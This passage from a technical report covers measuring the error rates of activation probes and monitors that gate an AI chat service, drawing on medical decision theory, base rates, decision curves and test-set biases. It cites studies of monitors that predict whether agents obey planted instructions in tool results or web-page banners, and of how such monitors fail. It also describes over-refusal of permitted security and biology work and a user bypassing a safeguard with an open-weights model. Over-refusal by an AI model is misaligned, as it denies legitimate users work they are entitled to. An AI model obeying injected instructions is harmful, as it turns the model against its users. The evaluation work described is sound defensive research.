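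A few developers publish base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same 1 in 10,000 as in the running example. These are signs of distress, not misuse, but they indicate how rare a serious problem can be on a general chat service. The estimated share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is 0.07%, seven times the share of messages. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low figures.

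With this much uncertainty, a requirement based on a single assumed base rate is unreliable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against AI-assisted deception, recommends reporting the PPV over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a PPV of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% when 0.1% are. At the lower base rate, cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises the PPV to 47.4%. A developer that wants to guarantee a minimum PPV should calculate the required FPR from the lowest base rate it considers plausible, but use the highest to estimate how much harm the probe will miss.

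### One threshold, several PPVs

An average base rate can also hide large differences between products, groups of users and topics. Suppose the million daily exchanges come from two products. A general assistant handles 900,000 exchanges, 10 of them harmful, and a tool for security engineers handles 100,000, 90 of them harmful. The same probe screens both, with 95% recall and a 0.1% FPR.

| | Harmful exchanges | True flags | False flags | PPV |
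|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 10 in 900,000 | 9.5 | 900 | 1.0% |
| Security tool | 90 in 100,000 | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Both together | 100 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

The combined PPV of 8.7% describes neither product. If the developer blocked every flagged reply, about half the blocks in the security tool would be justified, but 99 in 100 blocks in the general assistant would affect innocent users. The developer could set a higher threshold for the assistant, or run the probe there only on certain topics. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, to raise the base rate among the cases the defence examines.

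The table assumes that the FPR is the same in both products, which is unlikely because security engineers routinely ask harmless questions that resemble an attacker's. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all designed to look suspicious. If the probe's FPR in the security tool were 1% instead of 0.1%, its PPV would fall from 46% to about 8%, eliminating most of the advantage of the higher base rate.

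The developer therefore needs a separate base rate and FPR for each product or group in which a flag will trigger an action, but not a separate audit for each. Pinterest, for example, draws one daily sample and breaks the results down by part of the site, viewers' country and age of the content. Smaller groups have fewer violations in the sample, so the developer has to plan for a wider range of PPVs.

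## Weighing false alarms against missed harm

A gate can be worth using even if more than 99% of its flags are wrong. At an FPR of 1% and a recall of 95%, the probe in the running example flags 95 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones a day, so its PPV is 0.94%. Whether the developer should block those replies depends on how much good a correct block does and how much damage a wrong one does.

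Let B be the benefit of blocking a harmful exchange, measured in units of the harm done by blocking a harmless one. If B is 1,000, the day's 95 correct blocks bring 95,000 units of benefit and the 9,999 false alarms do 9,999 units of harm, for a net gain of 85,001. If B is 50, the benefit is only 4,750, and blocking does a net harm of 5,249. Benefit and harm are equal when B is 9,999 / 95, or about 105.

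### The threshold rule

Doctors face the same choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for this in 1975. Let P be the probability that an exchange is harmful. Blocking it brings an expected benefit of P × B and an expected cost of (1 − P) × C, so the block is worthwhile when:

P × B > (1 − P) × C

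Solving for P gives the threshold:

P > C / (C + B)

If B is 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, and the probe's PPV is nine times the threshold. If B is 50, the threshold is 2.0%, about twice the PPV.

B and C are both differences between acting and not acting. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit as how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm as how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment. For a gate, C is the gap between what a harmless user would have received and what they get after the flag. It is small if a weaker model answers instead, and large if the developer suspends the account. If suspending a harmless user does 500 units of harm, and suspending a harmful one prevents the same 1,000 units as before, P has to exceed 500 / 1,500, or 33%, and the probe's PPV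 is far too low.

Sometimes the best policy is to ignore the probe. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the upper one. With the base rate fixed, these become limits on B. If B is below 105, the developer does better by blocking nothing. Blocking every exchange would stop five more harmful exchanges than the probe does, but also 989,901 more harmless ones, so it is best only if B exceeds about 198,000.

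### The likelihood ratio at the margin

The PPV is an average over all flags, so it can be acceptable even when one group of flags does more harm than good. To choose a threshold, the developer has to look at the additional exchanges that a slightly lower threshold would flag.

The rule is easier to apply in odds. Blocking is worthwhile when the odds of harm, P / (1 − P), exceed C / B. For exchanges with a given score, those odds are the likelihood ratio of the score multiplied by the odds before any test. The lowest likelihood ratio worth flagging is therefore:

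required likelihood ratio = (C / B) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 10 if B is 1,000 and 200 if B is 50.

Suppose a stricter threshold on the same probe would flag 80 harmful exchanges and 1,000 harmless ones, a recall of 80% at an FPR of 0.1%. The original threshold flags another 15 harmful exchanges and 8,999 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of these added flags is 15% / 0.9%, or about 17, compared with an average of 95 over all the flags at the original threshold.

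If B is 200, the required ratio is 50. The average easily meets it, and the looser threshold gains 9,001 units a day. But the flags it adds lose 5,999 units a day, so the stricter threshold would gain 15,000.

The required ratio is also a slope on the ROC curve. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 15 percentage points of recall and 0.9 points of FPR, a slope of about 17. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of the flags added there. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, show that the average cost per decision is lowest where the slope equals the odds against disease multiplied by the ratio of the two costs, which is the formula above. ROC curves get flatter towards the right, so when harm is rare or false flags are costly, the best threshold is at the steep left end. Metz (1979), in *Applications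 of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, advises staying there for rare diseases even if the test then misses many cases.

Setting the probe's threshold to C / (C + B) works only if its scores are true probabilities. Otherwise, the developer has to measure how often each range of scores occurs among harmful and harmless exchanges, then find where the ratio of the two frequencies drops below the required one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that finding the best threshold for a badly calibrated score amounts to recalibrating it.

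Many developers instead choose the threshold with the highest F1, which combines PPV and recall without considering how much harm each kind of error does. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tests a classifier for harmful prompts, reports the best average F1 at a threshold of 0.74. It warns that a threshold chosen this way may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable rate of wrongful refusals.

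### Net benefit and decision curves

The daily gain can also be expressed as a number of harmful exchanges, which makes probes easier to compare. Dividing the gain by B and by the number of exchanges gives the net benefit:

net benefit = recall × base rate − FPR × (1 − base rate) × C / B

With B at 1,000, the original probe has a net benefit of 95 − 10 = 85 per million exchanges. It is as useful as a gate that catches 85 harmful exchanges with no false flags. With B at 50, the probe's net benefit is −105.

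*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares C / B to an exchange rate between false and true positives. In its example, a doctor would accept at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold probability is then 10%, which means missing the cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

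Doctors disagree about such exchange rates, and so will the staff of an AI company. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to handle this disagreement in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A decision curve plots a test's net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. The evaluator first decides which thresholds are reasonable and then checks which option is best across them. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the range because the test looks good there.

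Decision curves also show how a probe with a higher AUROC can be the worse choice. Suppose probe X catches 70% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1%, but its detection rate rises very slowly as the FPR increases. Probe Y catches 10% at an FPR of 0.1% and 95% at 5%. If straight lines join these points to the corners of the ROC plot, X has an AUROC of 0.85 and Y has 0.95. The ROC curves cross between the two FPRs. The table gives the net benefit per million exchanges, with each probe at its best threshold.

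| B (with C = 1) | Threshold probability | Probe X | Probe Y | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 50 | 0 | −19,898 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 69 | 45 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 70 | 90 | 0 |

With B at 50, Y should flag nothing. With B at 1,000, Y should run at an FPR of 5%, where it catches 25 more harmful exchanges than X but flags about 49,000 more harmless ones. Y is better than X only when B exceeds about 1,960. Metz makes the same point about crossing curves in radiology, where the choice depends on how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is.

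AUROC accounts for neither. Flores and colleagues, drawing on work by the statistician David Hand, explain that in an average based on AUROC, the model's own scores determine how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm.

Gao found the same conflict with a real probe trained to predict whether a model would refuse a request. Retraining it to do well at low FPRs reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at a threshold set for a 10% FPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and it raised fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at a 5% FPR reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. The result shows that AUROC and performance at a low FPR can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a better training method.

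### Harm that would not have happened

B is easy to overestimate because many harmful exchanges would never have led to damage. Doctors call the equivalent problem overdiagnosis. Vickers and colleagues count finding a low-grade prostate cancer as overdiagnosis, because early treatment helps only patients with high-grade cancers. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for malware out of curiosity may never use it.

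A developer can allow for this by splitting B into three factors:

B = chance that harm would follow × share of that harm the block prevents × size of the harm

Suppose a successful attack does 100,000 units of damage, one harmful exchange in 50 would lead to an attack, and a block prevents half of those attacks. B is then 1,000. If most attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and a block prevents only a tenth of the attacks, B falls to 200. If it is also true that only one exchange in 200 would have led to an attack, B falls to 50, and the original gate does more harm than good.

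Treatment thresholds in medicine change in the same way. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack exceeds 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. A developer double counts if its reviewers label an exchange harmful only when they expect real damage, and it then discounts B for the chance that no damage would follow, because the base rate already includes that discount.

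A block also prevents no harm if the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in more and less explicit language and gave them to Gemma-4-31B, an open model. In eight attempts per request, the model answered 12 at least once when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. Most of those 340 requests' answers were harmful.

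Karne then set two activation probes to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. On the indirect versions, the probes caught 67% and 71% of the requests that the model refused, but only 21% and 22% of those it answered. About a quarter of the first probe's catches were requests that the model would have answered. If the same proportion held for the 95 daily catches in the running example, only about 25 would prevent anything, and the break-even value of B would rise from 105 to about 400. The proportion could be quite different on a real service, because Karne's requests came from benchmarks, not users.

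A block also prevents less harm when the user can switch to another model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line before its cybersecurity safeguards stopped the work. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a model with freely available weights. An attacker looking for similarly simple vulnerabilities could have done the same.

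### Harms with no agreed price

For the worst harms, the estimate of B depends on probabilities that nobody can measure, however thoroughly they test the probe. Suppose a developer values preventing a biological catastrophe at one billion units, and a block would always prevent it. If one harmful exchange in a million would lead to such a catastrophe, B is 1,000, and the original gate is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten million, B is 100, and the gate does slightly more harm than good.

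Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false flags for this reason. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. This was close to the "block everything" option on a decision curve, applied to one subject. It was easier to justify than blocking every subject, because a weaker model answered the blocked questions, which kept C down, and users in other fields could still use the new model.

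By August 2026, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

The formulas also assume that benefits add up, which may be false for a catastrophe. Metz and colleagues point out that a person can die only once, so adding up separate risks of death works only when the risks are small. Stopping 95 of 100 independent frauds prevents roughly 95% of the losses. But if 100 people are looking for the same dangerous recipe and any of them would publish it, stopping 95 may prevent almost no harm. In that case the last few catches prevent far more harm than the first, so a single value of B is misleading.

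### Who receives the false flags

A probe's false alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles what it detects. Tom's Guide notes that a scientist and someone planning a biological attack could ask many of the same questions. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) reports that commercial models may refuse to analyse how an attacker could exploit a software flaw even when the product's owner has authorised the research. The developer in Cornelißen's account was also doing permitted work, since Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own.

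An average false positive rate (FPR) can hide a much higher rate for some groups of users. Suppose security engineers and biologists account for 20,000 of a million harmless exchanges a day, and the probe flags a quarter of those 20,000. These 5,000 false flags are half the total, although the two groups produce only 2% of the harmless traffic. The FPR for everyone else is about 0.5%, and the overall FPR is still 1%.

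Gao saw a similar concentration in tests of a monitor that read an agent's text. The monitor's false positive rate was 2.7% over all tasks but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging service Slack. It raised only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Counting every false flag equally is also unfair to these groups because false flags harm them more. A casual user who loses one answer can ask something else, but a biologist who loses a quarter of all answers may have to stop using the tool. If false flags keep security engineers from fixing vulnerabilities, they can even increase the harm that the gate is meant to prevent.

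Gao suggests limiting the false positive rate of the worst-affected group, or setting a separate limit for each group. This protects specialists better than limiting the average rate, but small groups may not provide enough data to check whether the limit is met. A single strict limit for everyone would also let more attackers through if the attackers ask the same questions as specialists.

Verifying users gives the developer information that the probe lacks. If harmful exchanges are a tenth as common among verified biologists as among other users, the required likelihood ratio is about ten times as high for the biologists, so the developer can raise the probe's threshold for them without changing how it weighs false alarms against missed harm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers this kind of access.

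### Explicit costs, budgets and other requirements

Assigning explicit values to B and C is the only approach that ties the requirement directly to the consequences of errors. It shows when a poor PPV is acceptable and lets others challenge the assumptions. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, explicitly weight different errors when comparing probes for Gemini.

The main objection is that the values are guesses. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, uses a formula for profit and loss that goes back to Charles Peirce, and concedes that the profit and loss are unknown in most applications. Metz and colleagues reply that doctors who make decisions already make these value judgements, whether or not they write them down. That reply is convincing for a gate, since any threshold trades some missed harm against some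 false flags. But the guesses may still be wrong, so a developer should calculate the result for a range of values. Flores and colleagues provide scoring methods that average the loss from a classifier's errors over plausible ratios of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm.

The more common approach is to set a false-alarm budget, where the developer fixes the highest acceptable false positive rate and picks the threshold with the best recall within that limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does something similar for a monitor that checks a model's output as it appears, choosing a single alarm threshold that provably keeps the monitor's risk within a set level.

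A false-alarm budget is easy to understand, and the developer can check it on harmless traffic without knowing the base rate or agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. It also suits a review team with fixed capacity. If the team can read 500 flags a day, the useful measure is how many of the 500 highest-scoring exchanges are harmful.

A false-alarm budget ignores what the developer gains by exceeding it. A 1% limit may be far too loose for a minor harm and too tight during a wave of serious attacks.

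A minimum positive predictive value (PPV) protects the people a probe flags by limiting the share of flags that are wrong, which makes it attractive for severe actions such as suspending accounts. If the minimum applies to the flags just above the probe's threshold, it sets a fixed ratio between the harm of a wrong action and the harm of a miss. A minimum of 50% means the two are equally bad, and a minimum of 90% means a wrong action is nine times worse. Developers usually apply the minimum to the average across all flags, which can still let through many flags whose own chance of being correct is below the minimum. PPV also depends on the base rate, which the developer may know only roughly.

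If a single miss could be catastrophic and false alarms do little harm, the developer may reasonably set a minimum recall and accept whatever false positive rate results. But the last few percentage points of recall can bring very many false alarms, and the measured recall may not hold against an attacker who finds a new way to evade the probe.

A developer that prefers to set a false-positive budget can still check what the budget implies about B. In the earlier example, relaxing the FPR from 0.1% to 1% stops 15 more harmful exchanges and blocks 8,999 more harmless ones. Keeping the budget at 0.1% therefore implies that B is below 600, meaning that missing a harmful exchange is less than 600 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If the base rate were ten times higher, the looser threshold would stop 150 more harmful exchanges, and the same budget would imply that B is below 60. A developer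 whose staff put B at 1,000 should relax the budget at either base rate.

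## Testing whether a probe meets the requirement

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to block flagged replies and requires an FPR of at most 0.1% and a recall of at least 80%, both per exchange. A probe can meet these requirements in a test but fail them in use because the test had too few cases, unrepresentative cases or wrong labels.

### The order of the work

Before collecting data, the developer should write down what the probe has to detect, what counts as one case and what will happen when the probe flags one. Changing any of these later changes what the error rates mean. For example, a "harmful exchange" could be one with a harmful prompt or one with a harmful reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), labels for the prompt alone matched labels for the whole interaction in only 57% to 63% of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs,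 depending on who labelled the prompts. In the full collection of 41,944 pairs, 53% of the prompts were malicious but fewer than 4% of the replies were harmful.

The developer then divides the labelled data into separate parts for training the probe, setting its threshold and testing it. Related cases, such as exchanges from one session, paraphrases of one request or repeated runs of one task, have to stay in the same part. Otherwise, the probe can score well on the test by recognising what it saw in training. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set for predicting refusals also appeared in the training set. Removing them lowered one monitor's recall only from 71.9% to 70.7%, but a developer can't assume the effect will be that small without checking.

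The layer should also be chosen using only the training data. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this and warns that picking the layer with the best test result makes a probe look better than it is. The threshold needs to be set on harmless cases left out of training, because training has already lowered the probe's scores on the harmless cases it used.

Finally, the developer runs the probe on the test data once, at the threshold already chosen, because repeated attempts make it likely that an inadequate probe will pass by chance. If 20 inadequate probes each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who changes the probe after a failed test therefore needs new test cases.

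### How many harmless cases certify a threshold

Let α be the highest acceptable FPR. Some score exists that exactly a share α of all harmless exchanges exceed, and any threshold at or above that score meets the requirement. The developer doesn't know the score, but can draw m harmless exchanges at random, set the threshold at the highest score among them, and flag only what scores higher. This threshold is too low only if all m exchanges happened to fall below the unknown score. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so:

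chance that the true FPR exceeds α = (1 − α)ᵐ

The developer wants this chance to be no larger than some small δ, such as 5% for 95% confidence. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative, gives the minimum number of cases:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Required FPR | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

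The number of harmless exchanges needed is always close to 3 / α, where α is the highest FPR the requirement allows. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing a PPV of 50% requires an FPR of at most 0.0095%, so the developer needs about 31,500 harmless exchanges. To guarantee a PPV of 90%, the developer needs about 284,000.

Reviewers can set the threshold without reading every exchange in a random sample of traffic, because it depends only on the highest score of a harmless exchange. They can sort the sample by score and read from the top, discarding harmful exchanges, until they reach a harmless one. They have to judge the few exchanges they read correctly. If they mistake a harmful exchange with a score of 0.99 for a harmless one, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the probe may miss most of the harm it could have caught.

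The minimum sample also gives a stricter threshold than necessary. With 2,995 exchanges, the average true FPR is 1 in 2,996, a third of what the requirement allows, and the stricter threshold lowers recall. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) generalises the method to lower thresholds. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, it is too low only if fewer than r of the m exchanges score above the unknown score that 0.1% of all harmless exchanges exceed. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this. For an FPR of 0.1%, the developer can use the second-highest score with about 4,700 exchanges and the fifth-highest with 10,000.

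A common shortcut is to set the threshold so that exactly the permitted share of the sample exceeds it, such as ten exchanges in 10,000. Tong and colleagues simulated this with a 5% limit on 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 points each, and only about half the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, a standard technique that averages over five subsets of the data, did no better.

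The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the probe will see in deployment. Suppose 3,000 harmless exchanges come from 300 sessions of ten, and the exchanges within each session all get nearly the same score. The sample then carries about as much information as 300 independent exchanges, enough to certify an FPR of 1% but not 0.1%. If the developer counts errors per session, the calculation should use the highest score in each session and set m to the number of sessions. A certified error rate may not hold if traffic changes after launch.

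### How many harmful cases a recall figure needs

A probe that catches 38 of 40 harmful test cases has a measured recall of 95%. Wilson's method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, keeps every true recall R that lies close enough to the measured one:

|0.95 − R| ≤ 1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / 40)

R, the share of harmful exchanges the probe catches, could be anywhere from 83.5% to 98.6%. With 100 harmful exchanges a day, the probe could miss between one and 17. Catching 380 of 400 in the test would narrow the range for R to between 92.4% and 96.7%.

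Catching 38 of 40 harmful cases meets the 80% recall requirement because even the low end of the interval is above 80%. Catching 35 of 40 would not meet it, because the measured recall is 87.5% but the true recall could be as low as 74%. The formula for harmless cases also applies to harmful ones if the probe misses none. For example, catching 59 of 59 harmful cases shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 95%.

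Harmful cases are hard to find. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random audit would have to cover about 400,000 exchanges to find 40. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied how to train probes with few positive examples, but not how to test them with few. Their probes detected spam emails and dishonest answers, and were trained on as few as one positive example. They compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all that were available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

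With one to ten positives, training on all the negatives instead of a balanced set raised the average recall of the five best probes at a 1% FPR by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. The benefit did not clearly carry over to a different kind of data. On text messages, the spam probes' recall was 3.1 points lower than with balanced training.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's style. Spam is also an easy concept for current models, and they caution that success on spam does not guarantee success on complex misbehaviour.

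The study eases the shortage of positives for training but not for testing. Its test set was half positive, with enough labelled positives to measure recall. A developer with only ten real examples of some misbehaviour can't build such a test set. Even if the probe catches all ten, its true recall could be as low as 72%, and any example used for training can't be used for testing. Synthetic examples are a poor substitute because they may be too alike. Tyagi and Heimersheim found some of theirs very similar to one another, and forty near-copies of four attacks provide little more evidence than the original four.

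### An audit of four settings

Gao ran this kind of certification on four data sets, at 95% confidence and with false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. The first consists of the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' study. In the second, before a small Llama model starts to answer a request, the monitor predicts whether the model will refuse. The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing planted instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In the fourth, an agent uses customer-management software in a web browser, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail its task.

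For each setting, Gao compared a text-based monitor, an activation probe, and a joint monitor that combined the two. The table gives the results for the joint monitor.

| Setting | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Recall and measured FPR at the 5% budget | Recall and measured FPR at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2%, 0.7% | 74.2%, 2.3% |
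| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9%, 2.4% | 78.2%, 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6%, 0% | 57.9%, 20.0% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, the monitors stayed within their false-positive budgets but missed about a fifth to a third of the positive cases, despite AUROCs above 0.93. Gao had set a minimum recall of 80% in advance, and no monitor reached it at both budgets. That minimum applied to this audit, and lower recall could be acceptable for some uses. With 69 harmless conversations, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest score, which partly explains why the measured FPR was so far below 5%.

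The AgentDojo results were much worse. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the budget. A secondary probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for ranking individual attempts. At the 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. The AUROC was measured on single attempts, but the recall was measured on groups of ten. The threshold therefore had to be above the highest score in almost every group of safe attempts, which is harder than being above the scores of single attempts. With 38 cases, the true recall could be higher than zero, but it is unlikely to be above about 9%.

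At the 10% budget, the main activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 test cases with safe attempts (18.7%), and the joint monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the cases used for the threshold and the test had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the excess probably arose because safe attempts at the test tasks tended to score higher. Adding more cases like the original 100 would not have prevented this. The developer of a real gate would need threshold cases that cover the tasks the gate will monitor.

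The browser setting had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed to certify an FPR of 10%. Gao set no threshold for this setting, so the probe raised no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting FPR of 0% as a success.

The audit has several limitations, most of which Gao acknowledges. The first two settings reused benchmarks whose results were already known. AgentDojo and the browser benchmark were new tests with rules fixed in advance, but both used one layer of one small model. The AgentDojo test covered one type of attack, and its 38 positive cases fell short of the planned minimum of 40. The results also depend heavily on counting ten attempts as one case. With a single attempt per case and a 10% budget, the joint monitor's recall ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. The audit therefore shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still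 be useless as an alarm and that a certified threshold can exceed its budget on new tasks, but not how often probes fail in practice.

### Unrepresentative cases

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein reported that a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, for example with the severity of their disease. This became known as spectrum bias, as *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* recounts. A test tried on very sick patients and healthy volunteers looks better than it will be in a clinic, where many patients are somewhere in between.

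In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in blood samples from residents of a German county. They calculated how well several Covid-19 antibody tests detected people whose blood could neutralise the virus, then recalculated after removing the 241 of 856 samples that had borderline neutralisation results. One test's sensitivity rose by nearly ten percentage points from 85.3%, and another's by nine points from 89.2%. Without the borderline samples, the figures were close to those the manufacturers had published.

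A published result can overstate or understate a probe's performance on the intended traffic. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, note that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity but higher specificity where the disease is rare. A developer therefore has to test the probe on the intended traffic and can't just subtract a few points from the published result.

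A probe test has the same weakness if it compares blatant attacks with ordinary small talk. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing a request to make a bomb into one to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly.

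Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report an extreme case in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They put banners with malicious instructions on screenshots of web pages and trained a probe on the activations of a model that reads such pages. The probe distinguished these pages from pages without banners with an AUROC of 0.998. Against banners of scrambled text in the same position, font and colour, its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. Against banners with harmless instructions it was 0.718, so the probe may have learned something about content, but most of the original result could come from detecting that a page had a banner with text. The test used only 20 agent runs, and it can't separate every possible cue because the scrambled text kept the letters and punctuation of the attacks.

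A useful test set includes harmless cases that look like attacks and harmful cases that don't. The developer should report the error rate for each group separately, because a combined rate would depend on how many of each the test set happens to contain. To estimate the overall false positive rate, the developer needs a random sample of real harmless traffic.

### Cases nobody checks

Reviewers usually read only what a probe flags, so they find its false alarms but not its misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy,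 and five of these have cancer.

Among people who had biopsies, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that, for each scan result, people without biopsies have cancer at the same rate as people with them. That gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. A probe's developer is at particular risk of this bias because user complaints and flags from other tools also determine which exchanges get reviewed. The basic correction works only if the test result alone determines which cases are verified. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension to several screening tests, which a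 developer could use if it records which tool sent each exchange to review.

Even the corrected figure is unreliable when reviewers find few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. The problem is worse at the base rate in the running example. Suppose reviewers read all the flagged exchanges, finding 95 harmful ones, and 10,000 random exchanges from the 989,906 that the probe did not flag. If they find no harm in the random sample, the corrected recall is 100%. If they find one harmful exchange, it represents about 99 harmful exchanges among those not flagged, and the corrected recall is 49%. The true recall is 95%, but this audit can't produce an estimate between 49% and 100%.

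Planting known harmful cases in the traffic avoids the problem, because the developer already knows that each planted case is harmful. The planted cases have to resemble real misuse, or the test will again have spectrum bias.

### Wrong labels

The reference labels themselves can be wrong, especially for difficult prompts. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel the 1,275 prompts in a widely used safety data set that were hardest for a classifier to label. The new labels matched the old ones on only 72% of these prompts. The annotators also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

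At low FPRs, a few wrong labels can change whether a probe passes. Suppose 10,000 test exchanges are labeled "harmless", but ten of them are harmful. A perfect probe would flag those ten and get a measured FPR of 0.1%, ten times a required maximum of 0.01%. Wrong labels on "harmful" cases also distort recall. If four of 40 cases labeled "harmful" are harmless, a perfect probe has a measured recall of 90%.

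Correcting test labels only where they count against a classifier can only improve its results. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the developers of a safety classifier reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on public benchmarks and judged that 51.5% were errors in the benchmark. Their classifier may well be better than its original scores suggest, but some of the answers counted as correct may match wrong labels, and a review of apparent errors never finds those. A fairer procedure is to have reviewers who can't see the scores relabel a random sample of all cases, as well as the disagreements.

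### Comparison with a text classifier

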